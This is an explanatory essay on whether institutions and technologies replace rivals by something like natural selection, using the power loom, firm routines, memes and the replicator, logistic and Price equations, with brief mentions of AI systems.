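# Selection among institutions and technologies: how social forms replace their rivals

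## What it means for one social form to replace another by selection

A social form is a way of organising people or production that can exist in many instances, such as the factory, the joint-stock company or the sovereign state. Some social forms have displaced others almost entirely. Farming largely replaced foraging, factories replaced household workshops, and territorial states replaced leagues of trading cities. Nobody planned most of these changes. Since the 1860s, writers have asked whether these changes came about through something like the natural selection Charles Darwin described in plants and animals.

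Selection is change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants have properties that make them persist, grow or spread by copying more than others. This definition covers both species and institutions. A form's fitness is the rate at which it persists, grows or spreads. A fit form may be good or bad for the people who live or work in it. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to firms that replace staff with AI systems, and to the AI systems themselves.

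### Power looms and handloom weavers

In 1800 nearly all British cotton cloth was woven on handlooms in weavers' cottages. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. By 1850 nearly all British cotton cloth was woven on steam-powered looms in mills. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen put the number of handloom weavers at 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Over the same years the number of power looms rose from about 14,000 to about 250,000. Power looms wove 10% of the cloth in 1820 and 95% in 1845.

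Mills may have replaced handloom weaving because somebody designed the outcome, or because manufacturers saw mills making money and copied them. Or perhaps hardly anyone changed how they worked, but mill-owners sold cheaper cloth and put the profits into more looms, while the handloom trade lost customers and shrank.

Edmund Cartwright and William Horrocks each designed a power loom, but neither could decide what share of Britain's cloth it would one day weave. Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little of machinery, set out to mechanise weaving after a dinner conversation in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without ever producing a profitable loom. Horrocks, of Stockport, patented a crank-driven loom in 1802 that went into commercial use.

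That depended on costs, and the costs were close. Horrocks's loom averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute over the working day, against 65 for a good weaver at a handloom. Allen's explanation of how so slow a machine could compete is that a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, that the women who tended it earned less than handloom weavers, and that a new machine for stiffening the yarn beforehand let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. His cost model puts the break-even speed at 33 picks a minute, given what handloom weavers earned between 1800 and 1817. Those earnings were exceptional, because machine spinning had flooded the country with cheap yarn and weavers were scarce. Had weavers earned only the 70% of a building labourer's wage that they earned around 1770, the break-even speed would have been about 70 picks, which power looms did not reach until shortly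 before 1822. So the boom in cottage weaving made it worth somebody's while to bring a poor early version of its replacement into use. (The 33 is a model's output, from reconstructed costs. That it lands so near the actual 35 is encouraging, though it is one match at one date.)

Copying and differential growth are harder to tell apart. Allen counted weavers and looms, and those totals change in the same way whether a manufacturer gives up cottage weaving and builds a mill or goes bankrupt while the mill next door expands. Allen's comparison with Ulster helps a little. Power looms could weave Irish linen with minor modification, and Ulster's manufacturers had close ties to Britain, yet they kept to hand weaving through the 1840s because a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. Power looms arrived after the Famine, once wages had risen. Seeing a method succeed elsewhere was evidently not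 enough, because the loom's advantage depended on local wages. But the comparison doesn't show whether existing firms switched or new ones took their place. That would require records of individual firms.

Copying can still count as selection in the wide sense if people copy a form because of what it does. If they copy it because a prestigious neighbour has it, the form's own properties don't explain its spread. Differential growth is selection in a narrower sense, closer to Darwin's.

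### Lewontin's three conditions

Darwin argued from particular facts about organisms. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stripped the argument down to what he called its logical skeleton, which has three parts:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
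3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. Lewontin reworded it in 1985 so that heredity concerns traits. In this version, offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. According to the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, this version is best read as a conditional: if a population meets the conditions, it will evolve. Evidence is needed to show whether a given population meets them.

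Lewontin's account appeals to social scientists in large part because it specifies no mechanism of inheritance and does not require scarcity. He noted that a population would evolve just as well if the resemblance between parent and offspring were cultural. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, selection against the handloom in cotton could be under way while the handloom trade was still growing. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, while the power loom's share of the cloth rose from roughly nothing to 10%.

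Firms vary in how they pay, equip and schedule their workers. They also have a kind of heredity, since a firm resembles itself from one year to the next, and its new branches and the businesses its former employees set up usually resemble it too. Firms reproduce mostly by growing. When a firm triples its looms, three times as many looms are run by its methods.

Technologies fit more easily in one respect, because we can count the copies. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. The looms varied (Horrocks used a crank where earlier designers had used cams), and loom-makers largely copied old looms when they built new ones. But looms do not reproduce themselves, and the people who build them can change the design at any point or borrow half of it from another machine, so which loom descends from which is sometimes a matter of judgment.

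The state is a difficult case because states seldom have anything resembling offspring. They do vary in how they tax, recruit soldiers and settle successions. Their laws and offices outlast the officials, and conquerors carry them into new territory. But because states are few and rarely reproduce, most of the difference in fitness has to come from which states survive and how much land and population they hold. A biologist might reasonably call this the survival of stable things, with only weak heredity.

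Lewontin was wary of extending the idea of selection too loosely. In 1970 there was plenty of theory about selection among populations, species and whole communities, but he remarked that direct evidence for it was almost completely absent. Social scientists have often been less cautious. According to *When will a Darwinian Approach be Useful for the Study of Society* (2017), many now claim Darwinian foundations for their subject, arguing that the logic of natural selection applies to cultural practices as well as biological traits.

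### What "without deliberate intent" means

Natural selection can act on looms, companies and constitutions even though people design them on purpose. Genetic mutations have no designer, but Lewontin's conditions for selection do not depend on where variation comes from. A variant that an engineer spent ten years perfecting can still do better or worse than its rivals and pass its features on.

Horrocks intended to make a working loom, and a mill-owner who installed a hundred of them intended to make money from his own mill. As far as the record shows, nobody intended power looms to weave 95% of British cotton cloth, and nobody had the means to arrange it. Selection "without deliberate intent" requires only that this last kind of intention, about the overall outcome, be absent or have no effect. People may deliberately design each variant and choose which one to use, while nobody chooses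 which variant becomes common. They may even foresee the result without choosing it.

One social form can also replace another because somebody chose it. In September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right by government decision. Driving on the right became universal there within a day, and the change can't sensibly be explained by differential survival between drivers who kept left and drivers who kept right.

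Design changes how selection works. In technology, as *Machine Evolution* points out, people introduce and remove changes deliberately, store old designs outside the machines, and compare many candidates before building any. An engineer can look up a forgotten drawing, whereas a gene lost from a population is gone unless mutation recreates it. These differences make technological change faster and less wasteful than biological change, though machines still face selection once they are in use.

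The idea that societies have an order nobody designed is much older than Darwin's theory. *Marx and methodological individualism* (Warren, 1995) quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who traces the insight "that history is the result of human action, but not human design" from Vico to Hegel. Elster credits Marx with turning it into a method of starting from what particular people did in particular situations and working out the consequences that none of them intended.

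### Why "it spread because it was useful" is incomplete

A technology that replaces its rival can be useful to some people and harmful to others. The power loom benefited mill-owners and anyone who bought cloth, but it was a disaster for the weavers. Allen found that weavers earned about 70% of what building labourers did around 1770 and far more than that in the boom years, but only a third or a quarter by the middle of the nineteenth century. In biology, too, a variant can spread at the expense of whatever carries it. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside the cell, although a fungus with only the mutant kind dies.

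Even when it is clear who benefits from an arrangement, the benefit alone does not explain why the arrangement exists. Many useful arrangements never catch on, and Ulster had no power looms in the 1840s, however much cloth they might have woven. The benefits also come after the arrangement, so they cannot have brought it about. Social scientists have nonetheless explained arrangements by their benefits from the beginning, a pattern of reasoning that philosophers call functional explanation. Harold Kincaid's chapter *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous cases. Émile Durkheim held that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, and Marx held that the state served the interests of the ruling class. Neither explanation requires any individual to have had that purpose in mind.

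The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known defence of functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He thought Marx's theory stood or fell with this kind of explanation because the theory holds, in his words, that "the economic structure has the function of developing the productive forces" (quoted in the socialist magazine *Left Voice*). An effect can't cause something that came before it, so Cohen located the cause in a disposition. On his account, factories spread because it was already true, before they were common, that they would raise output if people adopted them.

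Cohen also claimed, more controversially, that one can have good grounds for such an explanation without knowing the mechanism behind it. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and naturalists had good reason to believe something of the kind before Darwin supplied the mechanism. If a feature keeps appearing in just the circumstances where it would help, that is evidence that it appears because it would help. The mechanism can be identified later, and it might be deliberate planning in one case and competition in another.

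Elster would not accept this, because such a pattern can have another cause. Suppose that savings banks are found mostly in towns where a savings bank would do good. Their usefulness might explain this, but so might the presence of rich townspeople, who both create a need for banking and like to found institutions named after themselves. To rule that out, one has to show how the effect keeps the practice going. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster made this a formal requirement. A practice has a functional explanation only if its effect benefits some group, the people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect, the beneficiaries do not recognise that the practice causes it, and the effect sustains the practice through a causal feedback loop that runs through the group. He thought such explanations were justified in biology, because natural selection provides the loop, but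 almost never in social science.

His later chapter *Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection* makes the point more gently. No single event can occur because of its own consequences, but when a behaviour recurs, the consequences of one occurrence can make the next more likely, mainly through reinforcement or selection.

Elster seems to have the stronger argument on the substance. Cohen is right that a researcher may reasonably suspect a functional link before finding the mechanism. But such suspicions are easy to form, since almost any surviving institution does something useful for somebody. We can explain the link for power looms, which lowered costs at the prevailing wage and so made it profitable to build more mills. A claim about how whole economic systems replace one another needs the same kind of explanation, which is much harder to give.

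The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *Evolutionary Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1981), had meanwhile distinguished two kinds of link. In natural selection, a feature becomes common because the entities that have it survive or multiply. In reinforcement, the entities stay and their habits change. For example, one mill-owner tries a longer shift, likes the profits and keeps it, while another tries it, has a strike and goes back. Long shifts may spread to every mill this way without any mill closing. Van Parijs regarded both as evolutionary mechanisms and thought reinforcement the more promising one for social science, which is plausible when the entities are whole societies, since these rarely die out. Copying falls between the two, because one owner's success changes another owner's habits.

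Reinforcement can favour different things from selection, because it favours whatever satisfies the people making the decisions rather than whatever lasts. For example, a bank's managers may find reckless lending rewarding every quarter of a boom, even though it eventually causes the bank to fail.

### From Butler to Nelson and Winter

The idea that human artefacts might evolve is nearly as old as *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and the wedge as animals descend from simpler animals. Machines could not yet reproduce by themselves, but he suggested that this was no obstacle because humans did it for them. In his account, each person who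 improved a machine for his own convenience was helping to breed humanity's successors, which would come to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He recommended destroying every machine immediately, though it is unclear how much of this he meant. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Machine Evolution* opens with a passage from the novel in which a writer argues that the life of a man differs from that of a machine in degree rather than in kind.

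Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, applied the idea to institutions. In "Why Is Economics Not an Evolutionary Science?" (1898) he asked economists to stop describing states of balance and instead trace how habits and institutions change step by step, each change setting the conditions for the next. In 1965 the psychologist Donald Campbell described a general process, variation followed by selective retention, that applied to customs and inventions without requiring an analogy to genes. Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), added the replicator, meaning anything that is copied and whose properties affect how often it is copied, and proposed the "meme" as its cultural example. The philosopher David Hull then distinguished replicators from interactors, the things that compete as wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* covers how that distinction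 was later used.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned the idea into working models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which built on Armen Alchian's earlier argument about firms under uncertainty. In their models, firms inherit routines, the regular ways of doing things that persist from year to year whether or not anyone in the firm can explain them.

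## What is copied when an institution or technology spreads

Nelson and Winter treated a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes. An imaginary furniture maker can help test how far this comparison holds. Its foremen record the hours and timber spent on each job on a card, a clerk totals the cards every Friday, and the owner uses the totals to price new orders. The clerk and a foreman then leave to open their own workshop, a spin-off, and within a month they too are filling in cards and totalling them on Fridays.

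### Replicators and interactors

In Dawkins's terms, the card routine is a replicator if something about it affects how many workshops end up using it. It probably qualifies if it keeps owners from underpricing. Dawkins named three qualities of a good replicator. Longevity is how long a copy lasts, which for the cards means how many changes of clerk they outlast. Fecundity is the rate at which new copies appear, here the number of additional workshops that adopt the cards each year. Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its source, and no routine is copied nearly as faithfully as a gene. The former clerk, for example, has probably already redesigned the card, while animal and plant cells generally copy DNA with no more than one mutation per ten billion base pairs, a figure cited in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*.

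The workshops, rather than the cards, compete for customers, so in Hull's terms they are the interactors. Each workshop interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure affects which replicators multiply. If the furniture maker prospers, it may open a second workshop and install the cards there, and rivals may copy the cards. If a bad lease bankrupts it, its cards disappear too, however good they were.

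In *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004), the evolutionary economists Hodgson and Knudsen apply this distinction to firms. They argue that individuals have habits, organisations have routines, and both are dispositions rather than actions. The card routine therefore still exists on Sunday, when nobody is in the building. It is also spread across several people, because the foreman's card prompts the clerk and the clerk's total prompts the owner, so no single employee can take the whole routine to another firm. A clerk who leaves takes habits, but the new workshop has to rebuild the connections around them, which may be why successful transfers typically combine written instructions with a good deal of personal example and advice.

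Hodgson and Knudsen use four tests from Robert Aunger, a writer on memes, to decide whether this counts as copying. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the source in the relevant respects, the information behind the resemblance must come from the source, and one thing must become two. As described, the spin-off's cards meet all four tests, but the resemblance is in what people do, and the old and new clerks' brains need not be alike in any particular way.

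Their conditions for an interactor are more formal. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the probability that $i$ ceases to exist if $j$ does, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. A whole $w$, with a set $R$ of component replicators, must meet four conditions:

1. For every $r$ in $R$, $p_{r,w} \ge 1-\varepsilon$. When the firm dies, its own routines almost certainly die.
2. Every $r$ is part of the structure of $w$ and meets the outside world through it.
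3. For every replicator or interactor $x$ outside $R$, $p_{x,w} < \varepsilon$ and $p_{w,x} < \varepsilon$. The firm and the outsider can each survive the other's death.
4. The properties of $w$ determine how many successors its replicators can expect in a given environment.

The clerk's personal habits fall outside $R$, since the clerk keeps them after a bankruptcy. The accounts office usually fails the third condition, because it dissolves when the firm does. But a strict reading also excludes many firms. Hodgson and Knudsen count human individuals as interactors, so a new workshop that would close if one of its founders died does not qualify until it can survive without that founder.

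### What genes and routines have in common

Hodgson and Knudsen's wider programme, generalised Darwinism, holds that variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population with the right features, living or not. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008), in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism*, insist that this is a generalisation and not an analogy. An economist who models the flow of income with water in transparent tubes is drawing an analogy, which fails wherever money behaves unlike water. The laws of motion are a generalisation, because they apply to both planets and billiard balls despite the difference in size.

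On their account, genes and routines both belong to systems in which varied entities face local scarcity, keep workable solutions and pass some of them on. They leave everything else to the particular science. Biologists explain new variants by mutation and recombination, while people who study firms have to look at imitation and planning. The general principles also don't explain why a given variant won. Some birds have dull feathers because of predators and others have bright ones because of mates, and a biologist has to find out which explanation applies. Similarly, somebody would have to find out whether the job cards spread because they improved prices or because lenders liked to see them.

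Aldrich and colleagues also require that the recipient gain a new capacity that it can pass on in turn, so some kinds of spreading don't count as replication. For example, if a workshop's clerk already knows job costing and starts doing it after hearing that the neighbours do, this isn't replication, because the workshop has only responded to a signal.

This account is hard to disagree with, partly because it predicts so little. Its proponents call it a "meta-theory", a framework that has to be filled in with more specific explanations. It is useful mainly because it leads historians to ask questions such as what exactly passed from one workshop to the next.

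### Reconstruction instead of copying

The best-known account of what is copied is Dawkins's meme. Blackmore, in *Memetics does provide a useful way*, argues that memes must be replicators because people copy them, make errors and choose which ones to copy. She concedes that the science of memetics has not grown the way use of the word "meme" has. Critics object that ideas don't come in separate units. Lewens, in *Memes*, gives the example of the idea of a god, which makes sense only alongside other ideas. Hodgson and Knudsen avoid the word because its users can't agree whether a meme is an idea, an instruction or a piece of behaviour.

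In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that one item can lead to another very like it without the second inheriting anything from the first. For example, one person's laugh sets off another's, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber's objection would apply to job cards as well.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give examples closer to ordinary learning. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but nobody can observe its meaning, so the child has to infer it from seeing a dog and guessing what the speaker had in mind. A student taking notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking, because she reconstructs the right spelling from what she already knows.

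The spin-off may have done something similar. Job costing has standard forms, and two clerks who trained at the same college might produce similar cards without either copying the other. Mistakes can help distinguish copying from reconstruction. If both firms' cards have a column that nobody has used for thirty years, somebody copied it. If the spin-off's card keeps everything sensible from the furniture maker's card but lacks the unused column, the spin-off more likely reconstructed it.

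Researchers disagree about how much of culture works like this. Scott Atran, another anthropologist, argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that high-fidelity transmission is the exception. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes a continuum. Parents naming a baby mostly choose an existing name and leave it unchanged. People telling the story of Cinderella never repeat it word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are easy to remember. Presumably, a printed job card is copied more like a baby name, and a firm's way of handling an angry customer more like the Cinderella story.

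The usual reply to Sperber is that selection does not require exact copying. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, calls replication a red herring, and Claidière and colleagues themselves accept that selection can work without it. Godfrey-Smith, quoted in Bourrat (2019), thinks selection can work even if "everywhere we look there are degrees of similarity" and no type passes unchanged from parent to offspring. Selection does require offspring to resemble their own parents more than they resemble other parents.

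Suppose half the workshops in a town take 5 days after finishing a job to work out what it cost, half take 25, and only the quick ones have spin-offs. If the spin-offs of quick workshops take about 10 days, and those of slow workshops would have taken about 20, speed is copied poorly. Selection has still made the trade quicker, because the average falls from 15 days among the original workshops to about 10 among the spin-offs. Now suppose instead that every spin-off takes 12 days because the local bank wants figures by then. The spin-offs are identical, but selection has had no effect, since their average would be 12 days whichever workshops they came from.

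Sperber's objection is decisive in the second case but does not matter in the first. In a middle case, reconstruction pulls practices towards one of several stable forms rather than a single one. Those forms then behave much like discrete types, and selection can act among them. Aldrich and colleagues cite models by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd that support this, and also Henrich and Boyd's finding that sloppy copying does not rule out cumulative adaptation. Finding out which case applies to a given practice requires studying that practice.

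### Directed innovation and the charge of Lamarckism

The founders of the spin-off changed the card deliberately. They saw that wasted timber was reducing profits, so they added a column for it, and any workshop that copies them will get the column too. Critics call such change "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because a feature acquired during its owner's life passes to the next generation. They usually use the word to make a second complaint too, that people aim their innovations at a goal.

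Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* that neither fact rules out a Darwinian explanation. Darwin himself believed that organisms inherit acquired features. People also pass on their failed attempts at improvement along with the successful ones, so explaining how practices improve still requires something that removes the failures.

That shows that directed innovation and selection can coexist, but not that selection caused the change in any given case. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a process that Boyd and Peter Richerson named guided variation, in which individuals each alter a practice in the same direction, by reasoning or trial and error, and then pass it on to anybody. If every workshop in the town adds a timber column in the same year, the whole trade changes without one variant beating another. When owners instead compare the existing cards and adopt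 the best one, the process does resemble selection, since it changes only how common each card is. The two processes can be told apart because choosing among existing cards has no effect once all the cards are alike, whereas guided variation can change a population that started out uniform.

The economist Ulrich Witt thinks the spread of novelties matters more than selection in cultural change. Aldrich and colleagues reply that evidence must settle which matters more, and that their principles allow for either answer. That is reasonable, but it means generalised Darwinism could be true of an industry in which selection explains almost nothing.

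In *Cultural selection* (2024), Lewens discusses a case that other writers had used to show how much blind imitation can achieve. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia make poisonous manioc tubers safe by a long procedure that includes a two-day wait before they cook the bread. Lewens argues that imitation can't explain how the effective steps began. He attributes them to people who experimented and learned with some judgment, helped by a widespread taste for fermented food. Selection may still have preserved the procedure once it existed.

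### Where one institution ends

If the furniture maker buys the spin-off, the workshop may carry on with the same staff and the same cards under a new sign, unlike a mouse eaten by a cat. Hodgson and Knudsen compare such a firm to Jonah, who survived being swallowed by the whale. A firm can also go bankrupt on Monday and reopen on Tuesday with the same people and a new legal identity.

Hodgson and Knudsen use a legal definition, under which a firm expires when it completely loses its legal personhood, as in bankruptcy, but not when another firm absorbs it or when it splits. Researchers can count these deaths, but the count can mislead, because Hodgson and Knudsen also report that the routines of acquired firms seldom survive intact. A wave of takeovers could therefore wipe out most of the ways of costing furniture in a town without any firm dying by their definition, so anyone studying the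 cards would have to count the cards themselves.

Biologists also have trouble deciding what counts as reproduction, and so what counts as one organism. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) devotes two chapters to the problem. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because biologists can usually turn to clear cases such as mice, while the awkward cases among institutions include most large companies.

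### How Darwinian is it?

Godfrey-Smith's larger proposal was to stop asking for a yes or no. His "Darwinian populations" are collections of things that vary, inherit and differ in reproduction, and they range from paradigm cases to marginal ones along several dimensions. The list is open-ended, but five matter most here:

- Fidelity of heredity: how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation: how much the members differ.
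- Continuity of the fitness landscape: whether a small change in a thing makes only a small change in its success.
- Dependence on intrinsic features: how far success comes from a thing's own character, such as the length of an animal's legs, and how far from accidents such as lightning.
- Competition: how far one member's reproduction comes at another's expense.

In a paradigm case of selection, small improvements slightly increase success, offspring inherit them, and more small improvements follow. According to Burian's review of the book, when heredity is strong but the fitness landscape is rugged and success depends little on intrinsic features, circumstances determine who survives. The population then undergoes extreme drift, meaning change by luck.

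Institutions score very differently. The table rates three of them: the restaurants of several rival burger chains, a rule of the common law (law that judges build up case by case), and the nation state. The ratings are rough judgments, and another reader could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

| Dimension | Franchise restaurants | Common-law rule | Nation state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High: manuals, training, inspections | Medium: judges quote earlier rulings but restate them | Low to medium: new states borrow laws and offices from several sources |
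| Abundance of variation | Low within a chain, higher between chains | High: each court can narrow or extend the rule | Medium: large differences, but only about 200 cases |
| Continuity | Fairly high: longer hours change takings a little | Medium: one changed word can reverse a case | Low: a new tax may fail without officials to collect it |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | Medium: the site matters as well as the method | Medium: the standing of the court matters too | Medium: so do coastlines and neighbours |
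| Competition | High on the same street | High within one jurisdiction, slight between them | High over land, lower otherwise |

Franchises come closest to the paradigm case of selection, but only if the population includes more than one chain. Restaurants within a single chain are such close copies that there is little variation to select from, and the busiest one may be busy because of its location, such as being near a station.

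The legal rule's origins are surprisingly clear. In 1916 New York's highest court held, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, that a carmaker could owe a duty of care to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Other American courts adopted the rule, and when the House of Lords reached a similar one in *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, Lord Atkin cited the New York case. Judges cite the sources of their rules, which hardly anyone does for a way of running a kitchen. They also cite several sources at once, which makes the lines of descent harder to separate.

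Boudry and Friederich, writing about AI systems, treat that tangling as a further dimension. They argue that selection weakens as traits pass sideways between lines of descent, and weakens further when designers who foresee the results make large changes in one step. All three institutions depart from the paradigm on both measures.

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, is more pessimistic. He thinks cultural cases vary so much in how closely they resemble the genetic one that the hope of a unified Darwinian theory of culture is seriously weakened. He seems right to doubt that a single theory could cover both franchises and states with the same few laws. Godfrey-Smith's dimensions are still useful because they indicate where an idea borrowed from biology is likely to fail. For example, an argument that assumes gradual improvement is more likely to hold for restaurants than for constitutions.

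### Selection by persistence alone

The table does not show how rarely states reproduce. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases because they reproduce so rarely. A church that has lasted many centuries raises the same difficulty.

Selection in a broad sense can act on institutions and technologies. Hodgson and Knudsen, following the theorist George Price, distinguish successor selection, in which some entities leave more copies than others, from subset selection, in which some members of a population remain after others have gone. Choosing apples from a fruit stall is subset selection. Darwin's theory concerned successor selection, since offspring are not a subset of their parents.

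Suppose 50 of 100 states have a settled rule of succession and a 0.5% risk of collapse each year, while the other 50 have no such rule and a 1% risk. After a century, about 30 of the first group and 18 of the second should remain, which raises the share with a settled succession from 50% to 62%. After three centuries the share is about 82%. This counts as selection because the change came from a property of the states themselves. But by then only 13 or 14 states are left, so few that luck could outweigh the difference in risk, and they have only features that already existed at the start.

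New features can appear if the survivors change as they age. A state that lasts 300 years has more time than a short-lived one to find a second useful arrangement, such as a reliable way of borrowing, and that arrangement may help it last even longer. So persistence can build up some adaptation, but slowly, because each improvement stays in the state that found it. With copying, the first improvement could spread to 50 states, and the second could arise in any of them.

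Long-lived institutions often contain parts that multiply. The Cistercian order began in 1098 with one abbey, Cîteaux in Burgundy. Abbeys sent out groups of monks to found daughter houses. The order required these houses to keep the same customs and use the same service books, and the abbot of the mother house inspected them every year. By 1200 there were more than 500 Cistercian houses. The Catholic Church as a whole did not produce copies of itself in this way, but its monasteries founded others that closely resembled them, and some founded many more than others.

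## The mathematics of replacement

The Cistercian order grew by about 6% a year in its first century. If every other order had grown at the same rate, the Cistercian share of Europe's monasteries would not have changed. Replacement depends on differences in growth rates, and we can use fairly simple mathematics to work out how long replacement takes for a given difference and what can get worse in the meantime.

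### The replicator equation

Let $N_i$ be the number of instances of form $i$ and $g_i$ its growth rate, so that $dN_i/dt = g_i N_i$. Its share of the population is $x_i = N_i/N$, where $N$ is the total for all forms. A ratio grows at the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. Here the top grows at $g_i$, and the bottom grows at the average rate $\bar g = \sum_j x_j g_j$, in which each form counts in proportion to its share. Hence

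$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(g_i - \bar g).$$

In the replicator equation, a form's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the form's growth rate and the average.

A form therefore loses share whenever it grows more slowly than the average, as handloom weaving did before 1820 even though it was still growing. As slow forms shrink, $\bar g$ rises, and a form that used to grow faster than average may start to lose share. A share of zero stays at zero, so the equation covers competition among existing forms but can't account for the arrival of a new one. It also leaves out chance. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, it assumes either an infinitely large population or an average over many populations, which is harmless for 250,000 looms but a poor assumption for 200 states.

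Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 to describe strategies in evolutionary games, but it does not require breeding. Suppose no workshop ever opens, closes or expands. Each owner occasionally looks at another owner picked at random and, if that owner is doing better, adopts their methods with a probability proportional to the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that this rule of imitation produces the same equation. So even with a year-by-year record of the power loom's share, a historian could not tell copying from differential growth.

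### How long a replacement takes

With only two forms, let $x$ be the share of the faster-growing one and $s = g_1 - g_2$ its advantage. The equation becomes $dx/dt = s\,x(1-x)$. The odds, $x/(1-x)$, are easier to follow than the share, because they are just the number of one form divided by the number of the other:

$$\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)} = \frac{x(0)}{1-x(0)}\;e^{st}.$$

At a share of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. This rise multiplies the odds by 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.19, so the replacement takes $9.19/s$ years. If other monasteries had grown by 1% a year against the Cistercians' 6%, $s$ would have been 0.05 and the replacement would have taken 184 years. At $s = 0.5$ it takes 18 years.

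The form's share grows fastest around the midpoint of the replacement. At $s = 0.05$, the form needs 48 years to get from 1% to 10%, another 88 to reach 90%, and 48 more to reach 99%. The graph of its share over time is an S-shaped curve called the logistic.

Engineers found the same curve in sales figures. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, reported that it fitted many replacements of one product by another remarkably well. They tested the fit by plotting $x/(1-x)$ on a logarithmic scale, where a constant advantage gives a straight line with slope $s$. They measured a "takeover time" from 10% to 90% of the market, which equals $4.39/s$.

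Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprints their list of 17 substitutions. Synthetic rubber had a takeover time of 58 years against natural rubber, which implies an advantage of about 0.08 a year. Steel from the basic oxygen furnace had one of 10.5 years against open-hearth steel, or about 0.42. Allen's figures for the power loom's share in 1820 and 1845 imply about 0.21. (Two dates always fit a straight line, so this measures the loom's advantage and doesn't test the curve.)

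One number fits decades of wars and slumps so well that it is a little surprising. This is partly because a slump hits both products. Peterka notes that total output can be erratic while the shares move smoothly. He also shows that fluctuations in the underlying advantage average out over time, which follows from the formula for the odds: if $s$ varies, only its running total matters. But a big enough shock does show up. Synthetic rubber strays furthest from the line because of the effort to promote it during the Second World War.

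The list also includes the replacement of metal by plastic in cars, with a takeover time of 16 years and a halfway date of 1981, ten years after the paper came out. On that schedule plastic would have reached a 90% share by about 1989, but cars are still mostly metal. The curve summarises substitutions that were completed. Extending it from early sales assumes that the new technology's advantage will last, and whether it will is usually what one wants to know.

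Several processes, including imitation, can produce the logistic equation, so a good fit doesn't identify the cause. Metcalfe, an economist, treats the logistic curve as one case of a broader law of diffusion, and that law as a signature of selection among rival innovations. Peterka derives the curve from differential growth alone, assuming that each established technology must finance its expansion out of its own earnings. His parameters come from production costs and the investment needed per unit of output, so researchers could in principle use account books to test his version, which they can't do from the curve alone.

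### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks how common each form is. Changes in some property of the forms, such as how well people live in them, are often more interesting, and the forms themselves may change over time. George Price, who distinguished subset selection from successor selection, found a general way to account for both shifts in how common the forms are and changes within them.

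Work in periods now instead of continuous time. Let $w_i$ be the growth factor of form $i$, so that 1.05 means 5% more instances next period, and let $\bar w$ be the average growth factor. The next period's share is $x_i' = x_i w_i/\bar w$. Let $z_i$ be any property one can measure, and $z_i'$ its value among whatever descends from form $i$. The change in the population's average is

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i x_i' z_i' - \sum_i x_i z_i = \sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,z_i + \sum_i x_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

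The second step only adds and subtracts $\sum x_i' z_i$. Putting in the definition of $x_i'$ gives the usual form of the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first part, the selection term, is the change that would occur if every form stayed the same and only the shares changed. The covariance is positive if forms with more of the property grow faster, and negative if they grow more slowly. The second part, the transmission term, is the average change within the forms, weighted by their shares in the next period.

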